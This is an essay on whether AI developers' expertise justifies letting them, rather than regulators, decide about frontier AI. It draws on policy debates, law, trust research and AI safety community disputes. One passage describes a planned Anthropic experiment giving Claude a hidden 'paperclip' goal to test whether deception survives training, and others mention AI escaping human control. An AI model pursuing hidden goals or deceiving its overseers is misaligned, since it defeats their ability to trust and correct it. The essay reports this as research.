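# Does technical expertise justify trusting AI developers over regulators?

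## The argument from expertise and the terms it uses

According to the argument from expertise, the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) should make the decisions about it because they understand it best. Executives have made this argument, and so have some researchers who worry mainly that AI will do serious harm. Most governments have not yet decided how much they want to control AI, so the argument is relevant to laws that legislators are drafting now.

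A developer is a company that trains AI models. A model is a program that gets its abilities from training rather than from instructions written by hand. In training, computers adjust billions of the program's internal numbers until it performs well on very large amounts of data. A new model can have abilities that its developer did not expect. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Only a few developers train them, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. The term has no settled legal meaning, but the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, comes close to defining it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned at least $500 million in the previous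 year for an operator offering them to others. A model that its developer has trained but not yet offered to others would not meet that definition.

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set rules for companies and enforce them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration does this for medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has plenty of technical skill but is not a regulator because it lacks this legal power. Its work depends on the voluntary cooperation of developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A steward is whoever in practice decides how AI is built, tested and released. That could be a developer, a regulator, or several parties at once.

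### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers know more about AI than regulators do.
2. Whoever knows more about a subject makes better decisions about it.
3. Therefore developers should make the decisions about AI.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made the argument bluntly on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023. Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?* quotes him as saying that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible" and that nobody in government could get it right. He preferred to let the current companies define the boundaries. A month earlier, Fortune (2023) had quoted him making the same case more mildly. He said a government response would be clumsy because very few people in government understood AI, so the industry should try to get its act together.

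The difference between the two versions matters because a government can fix a shortage of officials who understand AI by hiring some who do, but hiring will not help if no outsider can ever understand it. Schmidt offered no evidence for the stronger claim. His own career is weak evidence against it, since he had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, and had brought industry knowledge into public work.

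*Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that Schmidt also complained in the same interview that premature government rules are always too restrictive. He wanted the "key players" to agree not to race to the bottom. This is an awkward remedy for someone arguing from expertise, because companies need such an agreement only if competition would otherwise push them towards lower standards, and knowing a great deal about AI doesn't relieve that pressure.

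Adonis Hoffman, a consultant who had held senior posts at the US Federal Communications Commission, made a fuller case the same year in The Hill's *Why self-regulation is best for artificial intelligence*. Self-regulation means that an industry writes and enforces its own rules. Hoffman's first of five reasons for it is industry expertise. He thought even the most expert federal agencies would lack the depth of understanding to oversee AI well. His other reasons are that companies can revise their rules faster than agencies can, that they can do it more cheaply, that good voluntary standards head off harsher laws, and that openness would win the industry some public trust. Speed and cost would favour companies even if regulators had all the knowledge they needed, so those arguments need separate answers. Hoffman also reports the case against him, including the view that federal enforcers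 would be more inclined than industry to protect individual rights and prevent abuses. Industry's expertise does not answer that objection, because it concerns motive.

Some critics deny that people with more technical knowledge necessarily make better decisions. In Today in the Markets' *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*, the international policy director at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center points out that lawmakers regulate farming and the prescribing of medicine without being experts in either. In *We can't regulate AI*, Jang gives the example of the US Congress, which in 1887 required railroad fares to be "reasonable and just" without needing to understand steam engines.

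The railroad example proves less than Jang wants it to. Passengers could see what a ticket cost, but nobody can tell whether a model would help an attacker break into a hospital's computers until someone competent tests it. A legislature that knows nothing about AI may therefore not know what to forbid. Still, the knowledge needed here is of what a model can do to people, and a regulator might have that without being able to build one.

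Even if developers know more and would decide better, it does not follow that they should decide. That conclusion also requires the premise that whoever would decide better ought to hold the power, and neither Schmidt nor Hoffman argues for that premise.

### Deference and delegation

Deference means accepting another party's judgement on a question of fact, while delegation means letting that party make the decision. The argument from expertise starts from good reasons for deference, but its conclusion is that decisions should be delegated to developers.

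Medical law separates assessing a treatment's risks from deciding whether to accept them. In the UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a pregnant woman with diabetes had faced a risk of around 9 to 10 per cent that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor had not told her. The doctor's policy was not to mention this risk, because patients who heard of it would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was against their interests. The judges accepted that identifying the risks of an operation is a matter for medical expertise. But they held that an adult of sound mind has the right to decide which treatment to undergo, so the doctor must take reasonable care to make her aware of the material risks.

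Mrs Montgomery could have believed every figure her doctor gave her and still chosen the caesarean, deferring completely on the diagnosis without delegating the decision. The case also shows that whoever controls the facts can control the decision, since a doctor who withholds a risk in effect chooses for the patient. Economists call it information asymmetry when one party holds relevant facts that the other lacks. A government that wants to defer to developers on the facts has the same problem as the patient, because it first needs them to disclose those facts.

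One of the court's exceptions lets a doctor treat an unconscious patient without consulting her if the need is urgent. A defender of developers could argue that AI may likewise move faster than a legislature can, so someone has to act in the meantime, and the developers are already there. That seems a fair argument for delegation, but only for as long as the emergency lasts. The comparison with medicine also weakens the developers' case in one respect. A patient mostly takes risks with her own body, whereas a developer that releases a model puts other people at risk, many of whom are not its customers, and cannot ask each of them for consent. Elections and legislatures are the usual, though crude, substitute for that consent.

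Politicians can also distinguish deference from delegation. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in 2026 that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", which is nearly the opposite of Schmidt's position. Yet according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to find out what they were seeing in their own research and how worried they were.

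The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that knowing more entitles someone to rule. In Cato Unbound (2006), he argued against giving more votes to people who understand economics, and he answered the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right about the laws were enough, the truth of Catholicism would give Catholics a right to rule everybody else. Estlund thinks a claim to expertise can justify authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones, could accept it.

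The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed with Estlund in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He answered that "because I know best", when true, is a much better ground for authority than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

Caplan has a point about majorities, but much of his argument depends on the word "accurately", and somebody has to check that accuracy. According to the philosophical article *Authority and Expertise*, an expert's authority is supposed to make up for the unreliability of the people who obey, so it is justified only if obeying does not leave them with very similar problems. A public that cannot judge AI would have to judge which developer to obey, and developers do not agree with one another. British MPs heard evidence that companies apply different safety thresholds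 and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, as Society for Computers & Law reports.

Not all AI developers want to be trusted over regulators. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked Congress for a law that would include independent auditors with employee-like access and speed limits on the self-improvement of AI models. Anyone who trusts developers to know what AI needs therefore has to consider that one of them thinks it needs legislation. Jang cautions, however, that companies may try to craft regulation to serve their own aims.

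### Three parts of trustworthiness

Even on plain facts, deferring to another party requires believing that they are honest as well as knowledgeable. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not the party can be monitored or controlled. They found that ability, benevolence and integrity came up repeatedly in earlier research on what makes a party worth trusting.

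Ability is the set of skills that lets a party get results in a specific domain, and it does not transfer well to other domains. A gifted analyst may be hopeless with customers, and similarly, a company that excels at training models may have no special insight into how those models will affect schools or elections. Benevolence is the extent to which the party wants to do good to the one who trusts it, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means that the party sticks to principles that the one who trusts it finds acceptable. A firm that put profit above everything would therefore lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who objects to that principle, even if it did so consistently.

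Expertise is evidence of ability, but not of benevolence or integrity, and Mayer and colleagues argue that a perceived lack of any one of the three can undermine trust. In their example, an employee has a potential mentor whose skill and honesty are beyond doubt. Perhaps she still shouldn't tell him about her mistakes, because he has no particular attachment to her and may use the information in whatever way helps the company most.

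The same example cuts the other way as well. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works can do real damage to her career. Put a well-meaning but ignorant regulator in the mentor's place and one has the strongest thing to be said for the argument from expertise. Regulators have to pass all three tests too, and officials have interests of their own, such as winning the next election. (The model describes trust between two individuals in an organisation, so stretching it to companies and states takes some licence.)

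Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from cooperation. People can work with someone they distrust if an outside authority will punish deceit. Much ordinary regulation works this way, so airline passengers do not need to judge the aircraft manufacturer's character.

### Who can stop a release

In early December 2026, developers still mostly decide whether to release their frontier models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets US developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and it expressly authorises no mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Practice may be stricter than the text. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the administration was dictating which companies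 could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes a de facto licensing system whose terms the administration had not published by October. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine one that does not comply. The United Kingdom lacks powers to halt an unsafe deployment, which the Commons business committee lists among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. Developers can also stop themselves, and The National reports that Anthropic is voluntarily delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

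Company control and public control can also be mixed. The Commons committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the result. Under that plan, the government would defer to experts a good deal but delegate fairly little. Other mixtures can give companies more control. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, grants that self-regulation gives governments technical expertise they lack, but warns that governments may later turn industry's rules into law even though those rules put corporate goals first.

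To judge the argument from expertise, then, one has to work through these questions:

1. Why have many AI safety researchers, who take the dangers seriously, preferred companies to governments?
2. Which decisions about AI are technical, and which turn on values or on who has the right to decide?
3. How much more do developers know than anyone else?
4. How far can a conflicting interest cancel the benefit of knowing more?
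5. What have developers done with their freedom to decide?
6. What have governments done with the powers they already have over AI?
7. How did things go in other industries where companies knew more than their regulators?
8. Can a public body get hold of expert knowledge and still keep the decision?

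## Why many AI safety researchers have favoured companies over governments

Some of the people who expect the most harm from AI have helped found and fund the companies that build it. AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from doing serious damage. Many of them fear that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, could escape human control and even wipe out humanity. The field overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with the rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer thinking.

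In 2022, the essayist Scott Alexander asked on his blog Astral Codex Ten why AI safety was so different from environmentalism, where activists mostly fight the firms they worry about. He compared AI safety to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which people from Exxon and Greenpeace all went to the same parties. He then defended this arrangement against people who wanted to shame AI companies or press for regulation.

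### Founders who shared the fear

Alexander began with the companies' history. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his 2007 doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, said that as superintelligence came closer it might be best to pause and analyse the systems in minute detail. OpenAI's founding announcement warned of how much damage human-level AI could do. Anthropic began when some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to start a more cautious company. Alexander reported that most of an early $580 million investment in Anthropic came from rationalists and effective altruists.

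Safety researchers who trusted one of these companies were therefore trusting people who shared their worries. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this is a belief about benevolence and integrity, so it would hold even if governments knew just as much about AI. It depends on the founders keeping both their views and their control of the company. Alexander already doubted that they would. He wrote that Google had been stripping DeepMind of its autonomy, and he thought Anthropic would probably eventually turn to building what it had warned about.

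Anthropic's founders had a further reason, which does depend on expertise. They believed that to lead on safety they had to build advanced models as well as write about them, according to Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. The reporter watched Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, plan an experiment on deception. His team would give a version of Claude an open goal, such as being helpful, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. They would then train it using human judgements of its answers, a standard method, and see whether the deception survived. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan thought that simple deception might disappear just because it was inefficient. Hubinger replied that if it did, they might not have tried hard enough to produce it.

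Nobody can settle that disagreement without experimenting on a capable model, but a university or a government institute with access to one could run the experiments too. The argument is therefore a good one for letting safety researchers work with frontier models, but a much weaker one for letting the companies that own the models decide what happens to them.

### Keeping a careful company in front

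People who work on AI policy worry about a race in which companies or governments compete to be first and skimp on safety work that would slow them down. A developer with a clear lead would be under less pressure to do this. If its nearest rival were a year behind, it could spend up to a year on testing before the rival caught up.

Alexander used this to argue against shaming AI companies. He thought a shaming campaign would do most harm to the companies most capable of feeling shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, firms that cared less about safety would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence to come from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates, and conceded that if they were 2030 and 2060 instead, the extra thirty years might bring a revolution in AI safety techniques.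 The argument therefore depends on how much time a slowdown would gain and how much worse the next developer would be, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

Several companies can also each believe they are the careful one. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports his view that staff there understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival will act as responsibly. If staff at two companies believe this, both companies speed up, and the lead that was supposed to allow time for caution shrinks.

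In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic on the forum LessWrong, interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Even the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced the day after CA23's post would last longer than that.

This reason requires only that a company be ahead of its competitors, not that it know more than regulators. A law that slowed every developer equally would give them all the same time for testing, without any of them needing a lead. Alexander was willing to accept some laws of this kind, but his main worry was that they would not apply to China.

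### A seat at the table

A company that builds frontier models can also influence its rivals, its customers and the politicians who write laws about AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls one version of this the "race to the top", which means showing by example that responsible practices are possible and then using market-like pressures to spread them. He gives an example from recruitment in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

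Amodei is not a neutral judge of his own success, but CA23, though critical, partly supports his account. It grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

Mowshowitz likes the recruitment story too, though he suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in. His main objection is that Anthropic pushes other companies towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which is a bad trade if even the best current practice is woefully inadequate.

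The strategy also may not require Anthropic to be first. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic had said "you can't do safety from second place". Yet Mowshowitz says Amodei has admitted that a company can still race to the top from second place. If so, the seat-at-the-table argument supports having a successful AI company with good practices, but doesn't give that company a reason to hurry.

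Alexander had in mind a smaller role, for safety researchers rather than for a company. The developers paid for good safety teams, gave them the latest models and were at least listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. He thought they might even help to draft a law that allowed only three big companies to research superintelligence, and only slowly and carefully. He called this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. As a "sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea, but he would have accepted it if safety required it. Even with this cooperation from companies, a government would have to enforce the rules.

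This kind of influence comes partly from expertise, because politicians want to hear from people who know what models can do. Money and market position probably matter at least as much. An academic who knew as much but had no product would find it harder to change what OpenAI does.

### Doubts about governments

Some of the preference for companies reflects a low opinion of governments. One complaint is that legislatures are slow. In a podcast interview in February 2026, Amodei discussed letting representative governments have a say in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes him as saying that he would not do this today "because the legislative process is so slow". This objection, like Hoffman's point about speed, would stand even if legislators were better informed.

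Another complaint, which Schmidt made, is that governments regulate badly. This does depend partly on expertise, but it should worry people who want AI built soon more than people who fear it. Alexander observed that the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped both industries. Someone who wants to delay superintelligence could count burdensome rules as a success.

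Governments might also turn AI into a weapon or use it against their own citizens. People with this concern could point to the legal battle between Anthropic and the White House. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that the White House had demanded that the company drop some restrictions on military use of its models. Amodei told CBS in September 2026 that one government "could abuse this technology just as easily as a single company could". He did not claim that companies had an advantage, and he suggested oversight by a combination of democratically elected governments, as Obsolete reports.

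Another reason is the fear that a hostile state will build advanced AI first. In an essay of 30 November 2026, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. Alexander likewise called China the biggest problem with regulation, since American rules do not affect it. But China is no more likely to follow an American company's voluntary policies. The fear of a hostile state is a reason to want someone else in the lead, which could be a heavily regulated company. When Alexander told people in AI policy that an agreement with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than making a superintelligence safe, and he conceded the point.

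A few people go further and doubt whether humanity in general should be in charge. CA23 lists, among the considerations in Anthropic's favour, that modern humans are not very moral, which might motivate the company to gather power for itself. Some staff may think similarly. The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press comment, cites a former employee who told The Washington Post that many colleagues thought it "responsible" for the firm "to acquire more power" because they believed they were building AI for everyone's benefit. Estlund's question to the would-be ruler, "what makes you boss?", applies to this claim to better morals as it does to claims to better knowledge. *Obsolete* objects that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build such AI at all, a decision Amodei has already made for everyone else.

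### Jobs, funding and friendship

Critics suspect that self-interest and friendship also influence this preference. People who want a career in AI safety often end up working for a developer or depending on donors with ties to one, and many have friends at the companies.

There is good evidence of these ties. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith describes moving from a foundation that had funded much AI safety work to a job helping design Claude's character. He showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he stressed that he spoke only for himself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the same foundation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. Alexander openly acknowledged that if the movement broke with the companies, safety teams might lose funding and model access,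 and the movement might damage its reputation among AI researchers, most of whom like AI research.

It is harder to show that the ties change what people say. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement against Anthropic. In November 2026 he said that many safety groups had privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding" (Dellinger, 2026, *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*). If that is true, it is direct evidence that money and relationships keep criticism quiet. But Hendrycks did not name the groups, and he had an obvious interest in making his support look larger than the list of signatures. Some people did not sign for other reasons. Nathan Lambert, who advocates openly downloadable models, agreed that Anthropic was seeking power but found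 the wording too strong.

Researchers' opinions of companies could also influence where they work. Someone who already thinks that a careful company is the best hope will naturally apply for a job at one, so the fact that company employees favour companies is little evidence that their jobs changed their minds. A better test would be to track whether the same people's opinions of companies rise after they take a job or grant. Even if they do, a researcher can have a selfish motive for believing something true, so critics would still need to answer the researchers' arguments.

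### How common the preference is

The available studies don't show what percentage of AI safety researchers favour companies, because they cover either a different question or different people. The closest look at the safety community is *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), which draws on 17 interviews that McLean conducted for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked AI safety experts how human-level AI would arrive, what could prevent a catastrophe and what mistakes the community had made, but he did not ask them to choose between companies and governments.

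The experts' answers give little sign that the community wants to leave things to companies. "Promoting sensible AI regulation" was among the ways of preventing disaster that they stressed most. When they named mistakes, common themes were that supporting the leading companies had fed a race and that the community had historically ignored policy as a route to safety. Four experts included carelessness by companies in their accounts of how AI might cause extinction. However, some of the experts thought that calling for a pause had been unhelpful.

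McLean warns readers to take his findings lightly. He chose interviewees partly for diversity of opinion and partly because they were easy to find, and he does not claim that they represent the movement. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an old and influential safety organisation that strongly opposes building superintelligence. This probably makes the sample friendlier to companies than the community as a whole. The interviews are also more than two and a half years old, and the companies have changed a great deal since.

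Larger surveys cover AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on safety. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, more than in any company or national government. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. Fear of military AI is therefore common outside the safety community too. But the researchers answered in 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

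The Pew Research Center compared experts with the public in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on answers from 1,013 experts and 5,410 American adults in 2024. Here are the shares with little or no confidence in each institution:

| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

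The experts distrusted companies and government about equally. The public was slightly more sceptical of government, so in this survey knowing more about AI was not associated with a preference for companies. None of the three studies measures how AI safety researchers weigh companies against governments. The organisations these researchers founded, funded and joined show that many of them have favoured companies, but whether most of them ever did is unknown.

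### A divided community

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued on LessWrong in 2025 that the AI safety community had split into two camps. One wants to race to superintelligence safely, usually on the grounds that someone will build it anyway, while the other wants nobody to race. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, which is much less sympathetic, describes nearly the same split, between Anthropic loyalists and people who would shut the race down.

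Much of the disagreement depends on how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great if the problem is difficult but solvable with its methods, since a company that cares and runs its operations well could then succeed. If the problem is much harder than that, the outlook is grim whoever is in charge. MIRI takes the second view. Its president, Nate Soares, co-wrote a 2025 book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title makes no exception for responsible developers. On this view, a company's plans should be rejected however good its intentions are.

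Governments would have to enforce that refusal, using far greater powers than ordinary regulators have. MIRI has proposed an agreement between the United States and China that would gather AI chips in declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research. Dossier calls this tyranny and complains that both camps want to take power from individuals and give it to a central authority. The language is exaggerated, but it is reasonable to worry that the powers needed to stop AI could be abused. People who favour companies because they fear governments have even more reason to fear this plan than ordinary regulation.

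Others changed their minds after seeing a company from the inside. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board, which was supposed to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. In November 2023 they joined the majority that dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and both women left the board. They wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that they had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's attempt to govern itself, but had concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand profit incentives. They wanted governments to start building effective regulation. Two of their successors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, rejected their account in the same magazine, citing an outside review which found that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal.

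Even if the successors are right about the motive, the episode damages the case for trusting a company's own safeguards. The board had the formal power to remove Altman but could not make his removal last. This doesn't cast doubt on the founders' expertise, but it does suggest that a structure designed to protect their original intentions can fail as soon as employees and investors want something else.

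The sharpest break came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, with *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by CAIS. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Constantin's (2026) summary in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, CAIS also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping earlier commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken safety bills. The National counted at least 80 prominent signatories on the first day. Six days later there were more than 1,000, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the CAIS newsletter.

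Soares and Tegmark both signed, as did Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher, and the leaders of several groups that campaign for a pause. A sizeable part of the safety community now publicly rejects the company that many of its members had regarded as their own. But signing does not show that they would rather trust governments, because the statement contains no proposal for who should decide instead. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Dellinger explains that Verdon worries Anthropic will use regulation to bind its competitors. A safety campaigner could sign the same sentence because she wants tighter rules for all AI companies.

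Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Amodei had already defended the company's record against Calvin's similar complaints, citing costly choices such as delaying the release of a model and supporting limits on chip exports. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks Anthropic had little alternative in several cases. Amodei wrote in his essay of 30 November that he was carrying on because he believes AI can be built safely. KTVU quotes his promise that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", which leaves Anthropic to judge when to do so.

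## Separating technical questions from questions of value and authority

Amodei promised to stop if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That judgment depends on what the company's models will do and on how much danger counts as safe. Anthropic knows a great deal about its models, but it is much less obvious that it knows better than anyone else how much danger other people should have to accept.

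Most decisions about AI mix facts and values like this. Take a developer that has to decide whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its decision contains at least seven questions:

| Question | Who knows most |
|---|---|
| What can the model do? | The developer, with help from biologists and weapons experts |
| Will its safeguards hold? | The developer, and outsiders who try to break them |
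| Who might misuse it? | Intelligence agencies and the police |
| How well would hospitals cope? | Hospitals and public health agencies |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Nobody, because the answer depends on values |
| Who would bear the risk? | Epidemiologists and economists, though they cannot say whether the result is fair |
| Who may decide? | Nobody can settle this by knowing more about AI |

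### Who knows what about a release

A developer can test its model before anyone else can, but it may still not know how dangerous the model is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. It estimates the chance that the whole attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If a model made the planning perfect but the attacker still had only a 1 in 100 chance of getting through a later stage, the whole attack would have at most a 1 in 100 chance of success.

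Most tests cover the early stages of a biological attack, where attackers mainly lack information. On one virology test, the best models score about 52 per cent and human experts about 22 per cent. Later stages require materials and hands-on skill, and evaluators have no agreed way to measure how much AI helps there. Anterola and colleagues therefore want biosecurity specialists, biological-weapons experts and biodefence practitioners to estimate the chances. Cybersecurity experts can check their estimates against decades of recorded break-ins, but these experts could not check theirs because there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks.

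Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, checking customers' identities and watching for suspicious use. The developer knows how it designed these safeguards, but to judge whether they work, it also needs to know how often false documents get past identity checks, how easily users can trick the model, and how well it protects the model's files from theft. Standards bodies, certification laboratories and security researchers each hold some of this evidence. Safeguards also depend on how the model is released, because anyone who can download its files can copy them and remove the safeguards.

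Governments know the most about who might misuse the model. An intelligence agency might learn that a group is trying to recruit a biologist, but be unable to tell a company without exposing its source. Police and prosecutors know how people who tried to make weapons went about it, and inspectors can find out whether suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Governments also hold most of the practical knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons, because states ran nearly all the programmes that made them. American law keeps nuclear weapon designs secret, so a developer cannot properly test on its own whether its model has produced one. Officials with security clearance would have to help write the questions and mark the answers.

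Outsiders have trouble checking secret knowledge. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American and British governments claimed that Iraq had biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. A government that blocked the release of an AI model because of classified intelligence would be asking for the same kind of trust as a developer that kept its test results private.

To judge well how capable a model can be before it needs more protections, a developer has to study more than the model. The same model is more dangerous in a country where doctors would be slow to notice an unusual outbreak. Hospitals and public health agencies know how quickly doctors would notice one, and how many beds and vaccine doses the country has. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects developers to keep revising the levels of capability at which they add protections, partly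 because society's infrastructure is adapting to AI.

No test can show how much risk is acceptable. In some older industries, a public body sets the figure, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to be at most 1 in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

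AI developers mostly set their own limits, usually based on what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm. Many also consider only how much risk a new model adds compared with, for example, a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk could then keep rising unnoticed, because each release adds only a little. Legislators have begun to set some numbers themselves. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. That definition establishes which events developers should worry about, but not how unlikely those events have to be.

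A contagious disease could kill people in countries where the developer has no customers. National regulators don't answer to everyone at risk either, since an American regulator is accountable to American voters but not to people in Kenya or Peru.

### An invented example

People who agree about all the facts can still disagree about whether to release an AI model. Suppose Ruth and Omar are making that decision. They agree that the model would bring $20 billion of benefit a year and add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an event that kills 100,000 people.

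That is an average of 100 extra deaths a year, since 0.1 per cent of 100,000 is 100. If Ruth values each life at 10 million dollars, the deaths cost 1 billion dollars, which is far less than the benefit, so she releases the model. Omar uses the same figures but thinks a catastrophe is thirty times as bad as the same number of separate deaths, so he puts the cost at 30 billion dollars and refuses to release it.

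Ruth and Omar could not settle which of them is right by learning what a developer knows about its model. Ruth could say that someone who dies in a pandemic loses no more than someone who dies in a car crash. Omar could answer that 100,000 deaths at once might also bring down a government, or that it is especially bad to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it. His point about consent is purely moral, but his point about governments is partly factual, so a historian or a public health expert might be able to persuade him that thirty is too high.

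Better technical estimates could still end the argument. Ruth would release if the added risk were below 2 percentage points a year, and Omar would release only if it were below about 0.07. If an expert could show that the true figure was 0.01, both would agree to release. But if it were between 0.07 and 2, they would keep disagreeing however accurate the estimate, and estimates of biological risk are rarely good enough to rule out such a wide range.

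Real cases are harder because people also disagree about the facts and about who should receive the benefits. Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis is badly suited to dangerous and highly uncertain decisions, and that it handles unquantifiable harms poorly. If a developer announces only that a model's benefits outweigh its risks, outsiders can't tell whether it reasoned like Ruth or like Omar.

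### How values affect technical findings

In the example, Ruth and Omar got the technical estimates first and applied their values afterwards. Some philosophers of science deny that people can separate the two so neatly. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should require much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough.

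Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) illustrates it with research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Researchers who demand stronger statistical evidence will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. They can reduce both kinds of error only with a better study, and even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

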